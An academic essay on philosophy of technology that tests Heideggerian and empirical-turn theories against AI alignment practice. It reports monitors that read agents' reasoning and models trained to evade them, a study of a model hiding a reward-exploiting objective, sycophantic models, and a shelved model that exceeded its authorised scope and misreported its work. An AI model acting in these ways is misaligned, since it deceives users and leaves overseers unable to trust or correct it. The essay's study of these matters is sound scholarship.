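In January 2018 Pieter Lemmens and Yoni Van Den Eede held a workshop in Nijmegen to bring Ihde together with Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher who also made technology central to human experience. In their introduction to the resulting journal issue, *Rethinking Technology in the Anthropocene*, Lemmens and Van Den Eede (2021) give two reasons for asking about Technology with a capital T again. The first is the old doubt about whether studies of local uses can make sense of the conditions behind them. The second is that technology has changed, and here they mention the automation of every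 part of society through AI, the engineering of living things, and the effects of industry on the whole Earth. They also say that the empirical approach continues to prove useful.

The spread of a technology is a good reason to study large systems, but it doesn't show that everything in them has the same nature. Carbon dioxide from lorries and power stations mixes in the atmosphere, so climate scientists need to know the total, but they also need to know which sources produce the most.

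Lemmens's own contribution goes further, and relies on Stiegler. Heidegger thought that machines and their parts only respond to enframing and never bring it about, whereas Stiegler thought that technologies are themselves the conditions of human understanding. Written records, photographs and recordings are artificial memories, which Stiegler calls tertiary retentions, and they let people inherit a past they never lived through. He argues that without them no culture could outlast the people who made it. Even the first stone tools opened up a kind of world for the creatures who used them, and digital networks are now changing the conditions of thought again.

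Stiegler's view changes the transcendental critique. If he is right, artifacts are part of the condition that makes technology possible, so a critic has good reason to examine them.

Even so, Lemmens thinks that digital networks are making people's lives more alike everywhere. Almost every smartphone runs on Apple's system or Android, and he doubts that the internet really differs between cultures. Ihde had cited the sardine cans that gold prospectors left behind in New Guinea, which local people wore as ornaments. Lemmens finds this example trivial because the cans came from a completely different cultural world, and he thinks such surprising uses are becoming rare.

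Lemmens also argues that technology has a direction of its own. He cites the historian Bertrand Gille, who found that the technologies of a period form a system, which sometimes reaches its limits and changes, forcing the economy and the culture to adjust. He appeals to Simondon's idea of concretization too, which he takes to mean that engineers mostly help develop what was already possible in a machine. Feenberg drew a more hopeful lesson for designers from the same idea, so concretization alone evidently doesn't settle how much choice they have.

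Lemmens's evidence that people's lives are becoming alike is also weak. The two phone systems show that people have the same supplier, but not that they do the same things. Teletel's users also shared a network, and they turned it into something its planners had not intended.

Alberto Romele, who commented on Lemmens's article, objected that language, images and society also make technologies possible. Lemmens answered that all of these depend on technical supports. He tended to agree that Stiegler's view seems somewhat reductionist, but insisted that conditioning something is not the same as determining it. But technical supports also depend on language and society. A paper mill, for example, needs people who can talk to each other. This mutual dependence is a reason to study technology together with language, images and society, but not to put technology first.

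### Attempts to keep both levels

Dominic Smith wants philosophers to study particular technologies and also to ask what makes the facts about them possible. Smith (2015), in *Rewriting the Constitution*, calls this approach "transcendental empiricist" and draws on the French philosophers Michel Foucault, Jacques Derrida and especially Gilles Deleuze. He objects to how Verbeek uses the word "constitute". Verbeek says that an ultrasound scan helps to constitute the unborn child for its parents, meaning that it shapes what the child is for them. Smith accepts this, because "helps to" leaves room for the part that parents and doctors play. But Verbeek also says that technology here "constitutes" morality, as if the scanner were enough on its own. Smith allows that this may be a slip, because Verbeek is more careful elsewhere.

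In his paper for the 2018 exchange, Smith proposes treating transcendental questions as ordinary ones. To ask a transcendental question is just to ask what makes something possible, without assuming that the answer lies in a separate realm. Few empirical philosophers would have reason to reject the question in this form. It also need no longer have a single answer, since what makes a scanner possible may differ from what makes a chatbot possible.

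Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Earth, Technology, Language*, finds such conditions in shared ways of living. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in rule-governed activities, or language games, which belong to a wider form of life. Coeckelbergh applies this to artifacts, saying that a speed bump slows drivers only as part of the game of traffic, with its roads, cars and rules. Similarly, an ultrasound scan leads parents to a decision about abortion only where the law permits abortion and people expect parents to decide for themselves.

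The scan is a better example than the speed bump, because a speed bump would jolt even a driver who had never heard of traffic rules. But Coeckelbergh does explain why multistability has limits. People could in principle use a knife in countless ways, but their form of life makes only some of these intelligible to them. In turn, what people do maintains their form of life and can change it, though not easily. He thinks that what "artificial intelligence" is depends partly on how people talk about it, and that giving a robot a personal name affects how people treat it. A company that gave its assistant a first name might therefore change users' expectations without altering the model.

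Li and Hu look for common ground in freedom. Heidegger began his essay by hoping to prepare a free relationship to technology, and they think the empirical philosophers want one too. Their example is a student who uses AI in a library to outline a course paper. He can do this only because he already understands things such as computers, Wi-Fi and search engines, and they call this background understanding a horizon. When the program stops responding, the restart button matters to him instead of the text on the screen. If he learned that he was dying, the paper itself might stop mattering. Li and Hu conclude that no horizon is final, so people are always free to choose another, and that enframing is dangerous because it hides the alternatives.

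Li and Hu rightly criticise Heidegger's followers for looking down on the study of particular devices, since Heidegger accepted the ordinary definition of technology as correct. But "choose" seems the wrong word, because their student doesn't choose to see the paper as pointless; it looks pointless to him once he gets bad news. Li and Hu themselves quote Heidegger's remark that the way things come into view is never a human handiwork. Their proposal also doesn't help the student decide between two AI programs, since he could presumably have a free relationship with either.

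### Ihde's late reply

Verbeek attended the workshop in Nijmegen but did not contribute to the journal issue, so his part in the exchange has to be taken from his earlier writing. Ihde contributed twice. In *From Heideggerian Industrial Gigantism to Nanoscale Technologies*, he repeats his complaint that Heidegger had big industrial machinery in mind, and adds that scientists now work with processes at the scale of micrometres and nanometres. He thinks philosophers should start from the history of the instruments used in such work, and he distrusts Stiegler's use of Greek myths about the origin of technology.

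This is a good reason not to treat the power plant in the Rhine as a model for all technology, but it doesn't answer the argument from scale. The parts of a computer chip are tiny, but a company can put thousands of chips in a building and connect them to a network that reaches most of the world. A data centre looks much like the big industrial plants that Ihde thinks Heidegger's account fits best.

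Ihde's second contribution, *Postphenomenology, the Empirical Turn and “Transcendentality”* (Ihde, 2022), is a short reply to two commentators. In it, he describes the defence of Heidegger and his generation as a Continental "push-back" that has gone on since Achterhuis called the American philosophers empirical. Ihde would rather call the turn "concrete", to avoid confusion with British empiricism, the doctrine that knowledge comes from the senses. He believes particular technologies differ from one another, and credits much of his opposition to essences to the American pragmatist Richard Rorty.

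Ihde's preference for the word "concrete", which he calls a quibble, may help him more than he realised, because a philosopher can make a concrete study of something enormous. A country's electricity grid, for example, is a particular thing with its own history and faults. Someone who studied it would be studying technology on a large scale without saying anything about the essence of technology.

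### One model with very many uses

A general-purpose AI model seems at first to be a strong example for Ihde's view that an artifact with several stable uses has no essence. A company trains the model once, and people then use it to draft a will, practise Spanish, debug a program or write a fraudulent email. None of these uses is the model's real purpose.

But the prospectors could not control what became of their sardine cans. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retrain it and change all of these uses at once. If it makes the model more cautious, the will and the Spanish lesson may both change, though the people involved are otherwise unconnected. Someone who studied only Spanish lessons would not learn why the lessons had changed. Lemmens's point about the two phone systems is stronger here, because a model contributes to what its users produce. His point is weaker for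 models that anyone can download and modify, since the developer can't take back the copies.

A Heideggerian may add that a model available for any purpose is closer to standing-reserve than the power plant, which supplied only electricity. That describes how the company offers the model, but it doesn't determine how users see the things they care about, as Verbeek argued about the telephone. Someone learning Spanish may love the language no less for having practised it with a machine.

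Such a model therefore gives some support to Borgmann and Lemmens, who want philosophers to look beyond single uses. It does not support the claim that all these uses depend on an understanding that no artifact could alter. The will and the Spanish lesson both depend on a particular product, which its owner could have made differently. To explain why both became more cautious, a philosopher would have to ask what the company did when it retrained the model.

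## What the study of particular alignment methods finds

Philosophers of the empirical turn promised that people would learn more from studying particular technologies than from theories about technology as a whole. Alignment is a good test of that promise because AI companies have published a fair amount about how they train, inspect and monitor their models, and psychologists have begun to measure how different chatbot designs affect users.

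### Ihde's four relations

Ihde's main tool for such studies is a list of four ways people relate to a technology and, through it, to the world. He drew a diagram for each, with an arrow pointing at what the person is attending to. In the first two rows, the brackets enclose things the person experiences as one. In the last two, they enclose what the person no longer attends to.

| Relation | Diagram | Example |
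|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I–technology) → world | Looking through glasses |
| Hermeneutic | I → (technology–world) | Reading a thermometer |
| Alterity | I → technology (–world) | Playing against a chess computer |
| Background | I (–technology–world) | Sitting in a heated room |

People who wear glasses attend to what they see and hardly notice the lenses. Someone who reads an outdoor thermometer through the window learns that it is freezing without feeling cold. Ihde calls this relation hermeneutic, from the Greek word for interpreting, because people read the instrument as they would a text. Someone who plays chess against a computer treats it as something like another person, a relation Ihde calls alterity, meaning otherness. Heating warms a room, but people notice it mainly when it breaks down.

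A man can have all four relations with a chat assistant in one day. When he argues with it about whether he was rude to his sister, he treats it as another person. When it explains his tenancy agreement, he reads the explanation to learn about his flat. If it tidies his sentences while he dictates, he may stop noticing it, and if it sorts his email overnight, he never attends to it. The risks differ too. Flattery matters most when he asks about his sister. A false summary of the tenancy agreement could cost him money, and he won't spot the mistake unless he reads the agreement himself.

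Researchers who use an interpretability tool are in a hermeneutic relation to the model, since they read charts of its internal activity to learn what it is doing. A risk score works similarly. Salas-Guerra (2026), in *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts*, considers an analyst who sees a software flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. He points out that a large bank and a two-person company get the same base score for the same flaw, so the number directs the analyst's attention to the flaw and away from the organisation. This is a useful illustration, but Salas-Guerra was arguing for his own scoring model, and he analysed formulas instead of observing analysts at work.

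People relate to an automatic monitor in different ways. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the one that OpenAI runs on Astra, its most advanced line of models. It can inspect an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has gone beyond the user's instructions, for example by opening sensitive information without authorisation. Employees who investigate an alert read the monitor's output to learn about the agent. For most users, the monitor stays in the background.

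Unlike Ihde's thermometer or the weather, a monitored model can have some control over what the monitor reads, because that includes the model's own written reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could control this reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitor. Still, employees who read the reasoning need some independent check on it, such as a record of what the agent did.

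The four relations therefore help researchers work out whom to study and what could go wrong for those people, but they give no basis for judging which relation is better. Someone who thinks people should never treat a machine as another person has to argue for that on other grounds.

### Postphenomenologists on language models

*Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) argues that language models call for an addition to Ihde's scheme. A thermometer remains a thermometer while it reveals something about the weather. But when people get a computer to do things by talking to a language model, each exchange also settles what the computer is for the time being, such as a calculator, simulator, collaborator or messenger. An office worker can turn a calculator into a collaborator by typing another sentence. This is a faster multistability than in Ihde's example, where sardine cans became ornaments only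 when they reached people with a different way of life.

*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) examines people who ask a chatbot to describe them. It draws on published blog posts and articles, a Reddit discussion, and earlier studies of people who wrote with ChatGPT. In one post, Adam Chandler asked ChatGPT to describe him based on all their conversations and got a flattering portrait of an eloquent, reflective person. He thought it "sounded like me without being about me". Another writer had to tell the program that he was not a photographer before it could make a picture of his life.

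Longo and Kudina describe four stages in these encounters. People first enjoy feeling recognised. Then they notice that the portrait is wrong or bland, and correct it. Many go on to share it, and other people compare it with their own. Over time, users learn what to expect from the model and how to prompt it, while its developers may retrain it on what users do. Longo and Kudina conclude that, because users judge and dispute what they read, algorithms don't simply determine how people see themselves, contrary to what the media scholar Eran Fisher had feared.

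This finding is more informative about chatbots than the general claim that they turn people into resources, and the study could have reached a different result. But the choice of material favours the conclusion, because people who publish a portrait of themselves usually have something to say about it. Someone who read that she was empathetic and thoughtful, believed it and closed the window would not appear in Longo and Kudina's material. Their stages show what users can do with a flattering description, but we would need a sample of ordinary users to learn how many do.

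Many critics call algorithms "black boxes" and want companies to open them to public scrutiny. Longo and Kudina think this demand for interpretability confuses how a system works with what is at stake in using it. They compare the critics to Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Uber drivers, for instance, have learned to exploit the company's surge prices without seeing its code.

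Longo and Kudina are right that most people wouldn't learn much from published code. But the drivers could experiment because they saw prices change every day, while the woman whose bank refused her a loan saw only one decision. She could not have discovered that the program relied on her postcode without some way of looking inside it, or many other applicants to compare herself with.

### What four arrangements ask of people

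When developers train a model on users' approval, users do little more than press a button to say whether they liked an answer, if they respond at all. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update.

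The ratings recorded whether people liked an answer when they read it. The man who asked about his sister could approve of the advice before trying it, and nobody asked his sister for her opinion of it.

Written principles can instead require users to accept a refusal. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. It allows Claude to act as a "conscientious objector" and decline a request, even one from Anthropic, but not to resist correction or shutdown by deceiving people or sabotaging their work. Publishing these reasons also demands more of Anthropic, because outsiders can find fault with them. By Feenberg's criteria, which concern who can contest a rule, this is a real but limited improvement, because Anthropic still decides what the document contains.

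Researchers who inspect a model's internal states have to doubt what the model tells them, while users have to do almost nothing and need not know about the inspection. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, described an exercise in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the programs that score answers, and to keep quiet about it. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth failed; it could only exchange messages with the model, without access to its internals or training data. The exercise is awkward for Longo and Kudina's view of black boxes, because something that mattered to users was inside the model and hard to infer from conversation.

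In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), Anthropic said these models could end a conversation with a persistently abusive user as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect them. The models were not to do so when someone might be about to harm themselves or others. Anthropic's main reason was the models' possible welfare, though the company said it was highly uncertain whether models have any moral status. Users lose little, since they can immediately start a new conversation or edit their earlier messages.

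All four arrangements give developers some control over a model, but they treat the user's wishes differently. Training on approval makes those wishes the measure of a good answer. The constitution and the power to end a conversation limit how far the model follows them, and inspection can reveal that a model has been satisfying the wrong measure. Heidegger's airliner, which stands ready for whoever needs it, is a good description of an assistant trained only to please, but a poorer one of an assistant that may refuse. A Heideggerian can still point out that the company designed the refusals too.

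### Flattery and apologies

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether flattery from AI models changes users. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. They then ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined themselves in a written account of a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that did not simply take their side. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that responded in one of these two ways.

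In the imagined quarrels, people who read the flattering reply rated themselves 62 per cent more in the right and were 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. When people discussed their own conflicts, the differences were 25 and 10 per cent. These smaller figures are probably the better guide to everyday life, since people already have opinions about their own quarrels. Cheng and colleagues asked participants what they would do, soon after a single conversation, but did not measure whether anyone apologised. They also compared two chatbots with each other, so part of the difference may be because the less flattering one made people more conciliatory.

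Participants nonetheless thought the flattering answers were better and were more willing to use that model again. A company that trained on their approval would therefore reward the model that left them less inclined to apologise. Adorno and Horkheimer noticed this problem when they refused to accept the public's satisfaction as an excuse for what it was given, and the study adds a measurement and a comparison.

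In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues reported a similar effect in politics. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased.

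These experiments support Verbeek's view that the details of a design can shape its users' moral attitudes. They give much less support to the claim that controlling AI makes people domineering. Researchers controlled the flattering and the disagreeing chatbots equally, by instructing each how to behave, and participants could ask either kind questions. If control alone caused the harm, the two groups should have had similar results.

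### Giving orders to machines

A better test would check whether people who get used to commanding machines begin to command each other, as Marcuse's French source feared. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Alexis Hiniker and colleagues, 2021) reports a small version of this test with children. An animated character taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. Later, each child's parent spoke slowly, and 15 of the 22 children said "bungo" to the parent. Only four said it when a researcher spoke slowly.

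A command used on a machine did carry over to people, but the children seemed to know whom they could try it on, and many were playing a game with their parents. The study had no comparison group, and "bungo" is a mild command.

In *"Thank you, Siri"* (2019), Nathan Burton and James Gaskin surveyed a broader group of 274 users and found no relation between how politely people treated digital assistants and how politely they treated other people. A survey taken at one time can't rule out a slow change, and rude people may not report their rudeness accurately. But if commanding assistants had a large effect on manners, the survey should have shown some sign of it.

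Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) followed people for longer in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot for about ten minutes a day or to play word games, and found no significant difference in their social lives after three weeks. This design is stronger than a survey, but the participants chatted with the program rather than giving it orders or insulting it. None of these studies observed how people treat a junior colleague after abusing an assistant for months.

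The evidence for a domineering habit is therefore weak, though the evidence against it isn't strong either. For the critique to hold, alignment would also have to make the habit worse, which isn't clear. People give orders to badly aligned assistants too, and an assistant that sometimes refuses might teach them some restraint.

Studies that find no effect on manners would not refute Heidegger's version of the worry, because a manager can say "please" to everyone on her staff and still see them as resources. To test his version, researchers would have to find out how managers who have spent a year delegating work to machines decide whom to keep when the company cuts costs, and compare their decisions with those of managers who have not.

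### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Shakeri makes a more definite claim about engineering, that alignment is a pseudo-problem because AI systems are instruments that need calibrating. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a fair test of this claim. The company had planned to release the model in October but decided against it after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

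OpenAI seems to have caused some of this while reducing what it calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. GPT-6.1 was better at avoiding this than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was still hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles.

Some of this fits Shakeri's account well. One can accept the test results without believing that GPT-6.1 cared about its task or resented its limits. OpenAI treated the failures as a regression in a product, looked for the cause, and kept refining the model, as engineers do with a faulty instrument.

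It is hard to say what correct calibration would be for an agent, because there is no equivalent of the known weight that a shopkeeper uses to check scales. Suppose a user tells an agent to sort out last month's invoices, and the agent finds that one of them is in a locked folder. A persistent agent looks for another way in, and a cautious one stops and asks. The right choice depends on why somebody locked the folder and whether this user has the authority to open it. Even if engineers call this calibration, they still have to get the system to pursue the user's aims within limits that the user may never have stated, which is how developers usually understand the alignment problem.

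Shakeri wants the machine to do the calculating while a human who will live with the consequences makes the decision. This works only if the human knows what the machine has done. A carpenter can see whether the hammer hit the nail, but someone who delegates a day's work to an agent relies largely on its report. GPT-6.1 was less reliable at asking permission and at reporting its actions, the two things the responsible human would have needed most. Shakeri wants to dissolve the alignment problem, but his solution depends on engineers having made progress on it.

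OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1 for not being good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

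Shakeri can still say that he was objecting to the attempt to make a calculator care about human values, and the case does not affect that objection. But then he has shown only that one description of alignment is misguided, and OpenAI could have agreed with him and been no closer to releasing GPT-6.1.

The case also shows how much a product can change between versions. In early September OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A few weeks later the company judged GPT-6.1 too unreliable at staying within scope. Results also differ between tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1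 Astra release over safety concerns*. A philosopher asking whether these models stay within their limits would therefore have to specify the version and the test.

### The charge of neglecting power

Critics of postphenomenology have long complained that it studies a person with a device and overlooks the institutions around them. David Kaplan warned in 2009 that without political economy and history, postphenomenology could remain "naïve to power", and Feenberg wanted its diagrams to start with humans in the plural.

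Ritter (2024) develops the complaint in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, noting that the arrows in Ihde's and Verbeek's diagrams always run from the human towards the technology or the world, never back. This matters for the automatic monitor because a user whose request it blocks may not have known it was there, so it makes little sense to start with the user's relation to the monitor. The company's relation to the user, through the monitor, is more important.

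Ritter adds that a technology can change the experience of people who aren't using it. Aeroplanes make the world look like somewhere one could travel, even to a person sitting at home. Similarly, someone who has never opened a chatbot may now wonder whether a friend's letter of condolence was written by one, and a study of users would miss this effect.

Ritter also asks how postphenomenologists choose what to study. If they pick the newest devices, they may miss more important ones, and they can't pick the devices that most affect experience before studying those effects. He concludes that they need a general concept of technology to guide the choice. They do need some guidance, but it could be more modest. Researchers could start with systems that many people use and few can refuse, and change course if the effects turned out to be small. A general concept of digital technology would cover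 an approval button and an interpretability tool equally well, so it would not help researchers decide which to examine first.

Longo and Kudina reply that the critics have misread the approach, at least in its recent forms. They follow Hannah Arendt, who thought politics depends on how the common world appears to many different people who can judge it together. A user alone with ChatGPT already draws on shared ideas of what a good person is like, and the model has learned from other people's writing. When users post their portraits, they begin to judge those ideas in public. On Reddit, one user said ChatGPT's flattering description was "basically everyone on Reddit", and another wondered whether they were all the same person.

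That exchange partly answers Borgmann's question about the combined effect of devices. No single user could have known that the portraits were alike, but users found out by comparing them. Longo and Kudina recommend that designers build in "productive friction", meaning chances to revise and dispute an answer, instead of uninterrupted comfort. The experiments on flattery suggest that this is good advice, but also that users may like the result less.

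But being able to discuss a system doesn't give users power over it. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update in 2025 is about the best example for Longo and Kudina, because users noticed the flattery, complained in public, and got a change without reading any code. Even then, the change depended on OpenAI agreeing with them, and they learned about the new training signal only because the company chose to explain it. With GPT-6.1, the company ran the tests, set the standard and decided what to disclose before any member of the public had used the model, so users had nothing to compare or complain about.

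## Whether the general critiques say anything particular about alignment

Ihde's complaint that Heidegger's analysis always comes out the same suggests an argument against anyone who criticises alignment as one more case of modern technology. Philosophers of the empirical turn supplied its parts, but the steps below are my reconstruction:

1. A critique tells us something about alignment in particular only if its verdict is discriminating, meaning that it would change if the features of alignment changed.
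2. Followers of Heidegger and of the Frankfurt School give one verdict on all modern technology.
3. So their critiques tell us nothing about alignment in particular.
4. A critique that tells us nothing about alignment in particular can add only a general unease.
5. So these critiques add only a general unease to the discussion of alignment.

Step 2 is too strong. Adorno and Horkheimer judged the telephone and the radio differently, and Shakeri welcomes procedures that let people contest a decision. A narrower version holds for Shakeri, who judges every improvement to the calculation the same way. But even if step 2 were true of all the critics, steps 1 and 4 would still be open to question.

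### Uniform claims and empty ones

No engine, whatever its features, can run for ever without a supply of energy. Knowing this, a patent examiner can reject a wheel that magnets are supposed to keep turning for ever without studying the magnets. A claim that applies equally to everything can therefore save people a lot of wasted effort, so step 4 is wrong as a general principle.

The ban on perpetual motion won't help anyone choose between two steam engines, but another uniform law will. The highest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends on the temperatures between which it works, measured in kelvin:

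$$\eta_{\max}=1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work, and one working between 400 and 300 kelvin at most a quarter. The same law applies to both, but an engineer has to put in each engine's temperatures to calculate its limit.

A claim is empty if it excludes nothing. "Every engine does whatever it does" is empty because it rules out no engine an inventor might hope to build, not because it applies to every engine.

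Shakeri's main claim seems to set a general limit, like the ban on perpetual motion. He argues that no refinement of a calculation can raise the question of whether to calculate at all. He also distinguishes uncertainty, which a program can express as a probability, from ambiguity, which requires somebody to commit to a choice and live with it. A woman deciding whether to move her father into a nursing home might know the chance of every outcome and still have to decide what she owes him. If Shakeri is right, better probabilities won't relieve anyone of that decision. That would be useful for a hospital to know, but it applies to every program the hospital could buy.

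However, we know what a working perpetual motion machine would look like. The equivalent for Shakeri might be a program that told the woman, without prompting, that this was not a matter for calculation. A language model can already produce such a sentence. He could answer that the sentence is only more calculation, because training produced it. But if he would give that answer whatever a program did, no observation could count against his claim, and it becomes hard to tell a uniform claim from an empty one. His advice to the hospital would still stand, because it rests on what the woman owes her father and not on what programs can't do.

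### Particular compared with what?

Step 1 is true only because of what "in particular" means, and that phrase needs a comparison. A critic might distinguish alignment from dam-building, one alignment method from another, or aligning a system from not building it.

Thomson's diagnosis gives no reason to prefer aligning a model to banning it, although one would expect general critics to do best on the question of whether to build. He treats the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause their work as another product of the urge to get technology under control. On his account, a company that aligns its model and a government that bans it could be acting on the same impulse, though he opposes neither. Marcuse offers more help because he wanted planners to ask which vital needs a technology serves, and a legislator could use that question to permit one system and refuse another.

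### Putting a dam in place of the AI

One way to test how much of a critique is particular to AI is to replace "AI" with "dam" or "thermostat" in its claims about control and see which are still true. Those claims may be true of AI, but they aren't particular to it. The thermostat is the harder comparison because it keeps a room near a target temperature without supervision. I applied this test to four claims that the critics make or could make.

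People answer a loss of control with more control, but this is as true of dams as it is of AI alignment. When a flood overtops a dam, engineers raise the wall, people who now feel safe build houses below it, and the next flood calls for a higher wall. A gardener whose thermostat lets the greenhouse overheat may buy a second one to check the first.

Neither example includes an opponent; the river, for instance, doesn't try to find out when the gates are shut. Joe Carlsmith's ten-essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) examines what happens when people expect the thing they control to have plans of its own. Carlsmith is a philosopher who was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His essays focus on the outlook of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to make the risk of AI destroying humanity widely known, and don't offer a theory of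 technology as a whole.

Carlsmith calls this outlook "deep atheism". It is a mistrust both of nature, which is indifferent to us, and of intelligence, which doesn't make an agent good. Anyone who thinks this way has a reason to take charge of the future before an agent with other values does. People fear the AI because they expect it to reason the same way. Carlsmith points out that those who call such an AI greedy for power can be open to the same criticism. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who wanted to put a "Gardener over the entire universe" to protect human values from ruthless competition.

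The mistrust can extend beyond machines. In an October 2024 lecture, Carlsmith asked whether, by the same reasoning, a superintelligent version of your best friend or your mother would also be a threat, since her values differ slightly from yours. So the escalation is specific to struggles between agents, not to AI, and people knew it from politics long before. It also depends on a prediction that capable AI systems will seek power. Carlsmith takes that risk seriously but considers the claim that nearly all such systems would seek power one of the weaker parts of the case. This prediction does not come from Heidegger, whose argument also applies to things without plans, such as a river.

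Carlsmith warned his audience against the temptation to decide that a danger is unreal because believing in it could justify frightening behaviour. General critics should heed this warning, because engineers who are obsessed with control may still be right that the dam is about to burst.

The critique that values become quantities to optimise easily applies to a thermostat, which represents comfort as 20 degrees. It can also apply to a dam, whose planners may put a price on the village they intend to flood.

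An AI system may have more ways of reaching its target number than a simpler device does. An ordinary thermostat can raise its sensor's reading only by heating the room, but a capable program with the same target might find the equivalent of holding a match under the sensor. In Carlsmith's broader version of this worry, libertarians and utilitarians can agree about many of the choices open to us today, but if each could rearrange every atom in the universe, they might produce worlds that the other found worthless. He admits that this is an intuition and not a tight argument.

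If the intuition is sound, a program that chooses among five approved treatments is safer than one that can invent its own, even if both use the same score. This point comes from researchers on AI risk. It is a reason to narrow a system's choices, but doing so would not change Shakeri's verdict.

The critique that **nobody examines the ends** also applies to other technologies. A government can build a dam to power a smelter without asking whether anyone needs the aluminium, and a thermostat will heat an empty house. The critique may even be less true of alignment, since people who write principles for a model have to decide questions that few dam-builders face, such as whether it should be honest or kind about a bad poem.

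But this is also the claim the critics contribute most to, because Horkheimer's question about ends has different answers for a company that publishes reasons for its principles and one that only collects users' approval. Like the law about heat engines, the question applies to everything but gives a result only once someone supplies the facts of the case.

**The makers shape what the controlled thing wants.** This is false of a dam, because a river wants nothing. It is also false of a thermostat, which has no desires for the dial to change, though we might say it "wants" the room at 20 degrees. Of the four claims, only this one is false of both substitutes.

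The claim that alignment shapes what its object wants is also true of breeding sheepdogs, which people have done for centuries. It applies only to things that can want something, and the Heideggerians deny that AI is one of them. Thomson writes that there is at present nothing it is like to be a language model, just as there is nothing it is like to be a chair. Shakeri calls the machine "world-less", a term from Heidegger's lectures of 1929–30. If they are right, training a model is more like turning a dial than raising a puppy, and the claim no longer sets alignment apart from adjusting any other device. But if they are wrong, they have mistakenly ruled out the most specific objection to alignment that anyone could make.

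The Frankfurt School is better placed to say something particular about alignment, because Adorno and Horkheimer had already accused the culture industry of producing the wants it then satisfied. But they meant the audience's wants. Applying the charge to AI requires some reason to think that the machine has wants that matter, and that reason would have to come from facts about AI.

### Lewis's poultry-keepers

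C. S. Lewis, a general critic much like Horkheimer and Adorno, came close to this charge in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, especially of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined it ending with a few "conditioners" who could decide what everyone after them would value. He compared earlier teachers, who passed on their own morality, to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

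Lewis had eugenics and education in mind. As Carlsmith says, people who work on alignment assume from the start that something like conditioning is necessary, at least for artificial minds.

Lewis's verdict does distinguish between cases, but on an odd basis. He thought that teachers who believed in an objective moral law, and considered themselves bound by it, were not tyrants. He might therefore excuse one laboratory and condemn another that trained the same model by the same method, because their developers held different beliefs about ethics. Carlsmith rejects this, arguing that even if there were a set of true values, it would not be all right to pin everyone down and rewire their brains until they accepted those values.

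He also denies that people without Lewis's moral law would have no basis for choosing. Someone with the power to make future people love cruelty can refuse because of what cruelty does to its victims, without first proving that an objective moral law forbids it.

Carlsmith then draws distinctions that Lewis missed, including one between creating Bob instead of Alice and altering Alice until she resembles Bob. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum that discusses AI risk, often answer the charge of brainwashing by saying that they hope to choose which mind to create rather than alter an existing one. Carlsmith replies that developers adjust a network repeatedly, and that at some stage it may already want something and not want to be changed. If it also mattered morally, further training would look more like brainwashing than creation.

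Carlsmith doesn't conclude that such training would always be wrong. In his example, a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is with a dart whose drug will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks we may fire it, but that we should feel very differently about using the dart on a law-abiding neighbour who likes to stack boxes of paperclips in her back garden. Both people's values differ from ours, but the dart is justified in the Nazi's case because he is about to commit murder.

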